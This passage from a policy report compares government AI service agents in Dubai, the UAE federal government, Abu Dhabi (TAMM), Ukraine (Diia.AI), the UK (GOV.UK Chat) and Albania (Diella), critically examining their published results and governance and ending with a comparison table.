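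The federal target does not appear to bind Dubai's own entities. The April announcement refers to "ministries and federal entities", and in November the Cabinet told only federal entities to connect their services to Mira. Dubai Municipality, for example, is neither a ministry nor a federal entity. If "all UAE government services" is meant to include Dubai's, the emirate would have to agree to connect them.

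Dubai will still feel pressure from the federal target, because Sheikh Mohammed, who announced it, is also Dubai's ruler, and Sheikh Hamdan attended the Cabinet meeting that approved the strategy. In April the Cabinet also approved a policy for sharing service data, including between federal and local entities. That policy could be more useful to Dubai than the 50% target, because the City AI Agent will sometimes need federal records.

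A family moving to Dubai from abroad would need Mira for the residence visas and the City AI Agent for the tenancy and electricity. Either assistant could take the whole request and pass the other government's part to its counterpart, so the family would deal with only one. The two governments would first have to agree on what data to send with the request.

### Abu Dhabi's TAMM app

Abu Dhabi is well ahead of Dubai in services for the public. Its TAMM app had 3.8 million users and offered more than 1,150 services at the start of 2026, in an emirate of about 4.1 million people, according to the Department of Government Enablement (2026), Abu Dhabi's digital government body. The department reports that TAMM resolves 95% of requests through AI and has completed more than 1.9 million cases in conversations with users.

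The 95% figure is the hardest to interpret because the department does not define "request" or explain what "through AI" means. If the 1.9 million cases were 95% of all requests, TAMM would have received only two million in total. But the department also credits TAMM with eliminating more than 36 million visits to government offices a year, so the app must handle far more than two million requests. The 95% may cover only questions people asked the AI assistant, or every request in which AI did something in the background.

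The 36 million avoided visits amount to almost nine a year for every resident, including children. The department probably assumed that each digital transaction replaced a trip, although many people would never have made the trip or would have dealt with several matters at once. It reports a more believable drop of 400,000 visits to service centres for a different project, on customer experience.

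TAMM's AutoGov feature already handles licence renewals, medical appointments and other recurring needs without a request from the user. This goes beyond anything Dubai has released. Dubai would benefit from knowing how often users reverse AutoGov's actions, but the department has not published that number or explained whether users approve each renewal first.

Abu Dhabi wants to become the world's first "AI-native government" by 2027. Officials in Dubai use the same phrase but have set no date and no measure for it. Abu Dhabi's digital strategy for 2025–2027 has a budget of Dh13 billion (about $3.5 billion) and includes four goals that an outsider could check:

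- digitise every government process from end to end
- put more than 200 AI solutions into use
- move all government systems to a cloud under the UAE's control
- introduce one shared system for resource planning.

The Department of Government Enablement (2025) counted more than 100 uses of AI across more than 40 entities by September 2025, so the total may well reach 200. But that total would not show whether people still have to give the government the same document twice.

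Dubai is ahead on the last of the four goals. It has had a shared planning system, GRP, since 2003, while Abu Dhabi is still introducing one. This may help explain why Dubai could launch 93 internal agents for 85 entities at once, while Abu Dhabi's best-known results are in one public app, TAMM. Dubai still divides its public services among seven apps, so the City AI Agent will need connections that TAMM already has.

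Abu Dhabi also has work left to do. The department declared in 2025 that it had moved from pilot projects to full use. A year later, partners at the consulting firm Deloitte said that getting agents beyond individual pilots was one of the biggest challenges for governments (Al Hammadi, 2026, *How Agentic AI could reshape government services in Abu Dhabi*). Deloitte has designed agents for Abu Dhabi's shared platform and would like to sell more, so it has an interest in describing the work as unfinished. Both accounts could be true if many departments use their own AI tools but few agents work across departments.

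The smaller emirate of Ajman has also launched an agent to renew trade licences, according to a Gulf News report linked in Al Hammadi's article. Gulf News described it in the headline as the first such service in the UAE.

### Ukraine's Diia.AI

Ukraine launched Diia.AI as a public test in September 2025. It works inside Diia, the government's digital services platform, which has more than 20 million users. Diia.AI could issue documents, while other governments' chatbots usually explained how to apply for them. A signed-in user could ask for an income certificate in the chat, and the agent would request it and deliver it to the user's account.

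An income certificate was a good first choice. The agent copies information from an official record, so it does not have to judge whether the person qualifies for anything. It moves no money, and the user can ask for another certificate if the first is wrong. Dubai could look for similar services, such as proof of address or a copy of a tenancy registration.

The figure of 20 million counts all Diia users, not just those who have used the agent. A more useful figure would be the share of conversations that ended with the right document, without help from an employee.

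Diia.AI also depends on official registers, which can fail. In December 2024, before the agent existed, a cyberattack on Ukraine's state registers interrupted some of Diia's services for days. When a register is unavailable, an agent should tell the user and keep the request until the register returns. The City AI Agent would depend on the records of dozens of entities, so at least one entity's records could be unavailable on almost any day.

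### The United Kingdom's GOV.UK assistant

The British government moved more slowly. In 2023 its Government Digital Service tested GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answered questions using pages from the government's website. It reported in January 2024 that nearly 70% of users found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. But the answers were not accurate enough for a government website, and the chatbot sometimes invented information.

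The test also showed that some users overlooked the risk of errors because they trusted GOV.UK, a problem that better models will not remove. Dubai's residents may likewise assume that an official assistant is always correct, so the City AI Agent needs to be more accurate than a private chatbot.

In January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to help build and test an assistant that guides people through services instead of only answering questions. It planned to start with job seekers, who might need advice on jobs, training and support. Anthropic said users would control what the assistant remembered about them and could opt out. The announcement said the guidance would be tailored to each person, but did not describe letting the assistant decide on benefits or submit claims on its own.

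The 2024 results are too old to show how accurate a current model is. They are still more useful to other governments than most announcements, because the Government Digital Service published the failures along with the satisfaction scores. Dubai could do the same after the City AI Agent's first trial.

### Albania's Diella

Albania's Diella is the best-known case and has the widest gap between what was promised and the published results. It began in January 2025 as an assistant that helped people obtain official documents on e-Albania, the country's online services platform. By September it had helped to issue 36,600 documents, or roughly 150 a day. That month Prime Minister Edi Rama named it a minister and said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders to make them free of corruption.

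The 36,600 documents are evidence that the assistant could help with routine certificates, but not that it can choose a contractor. An AI system does not take bribes, but the people around it might. For example, an official who wants a friend to win a contract for office chairs might write a specification that only the friend's chairs meet. An agent that compares the offers perfectly will still choose the friend. To prevent this, someone has to check the specification before the tender opens, and other suppliers need a way to challenge it.

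In December 2025 Albanian prosecutors placed the head of the government IT agency that developed Diella and her deputy under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. An arrest is not a conviction, and the case concerned people rather than decisions by the AI, but it shows why the officials who control a procurement agent need as much supervision as the suppliers.

Diella's title also caused a dispute over responsibility. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional, and the government's decree made Rama responsible for how the virtual minister worked. Dubai has avoided this confusion by presenting its agents as software, but it could follow the decree's example by naming an official responsible for each of the 93 agents.

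### The systems compared

| System | Internal or public-facing | Live or planned | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubai: 93 agents | Internal | Launched November 2026 | Targets only |
| Dubai: City AI Agent | Public-facing | Planned, no date | None |
| Abu Dhabi: TAMM | Public-facing | Live | 3.8 million users; 95% of requests resolved "through AI", undefined |
| UAE federal government: first four agents | Internal | Launched May 2026 | None |
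| UAE federal government: Mira | Public-facing | Planned from March 2027 | None |
| Ukraine: Diia.AI | Public-facing | Public test from September 2025 | Issues income certificates; user total covers all of Diia |
| United Kingdom: GOV.UK assistant | Public-facing | Pilot announced January 2026 | Only for the earlier chatbot: nearly 70% found it useful, but it was not accurate enough |
| Albania: Diella | Public-facing; procurement role is internal | Assistant live from January 2025; procurement role announced September 2025 | 36,600 documents by September 2025; none of these results concern tenders |
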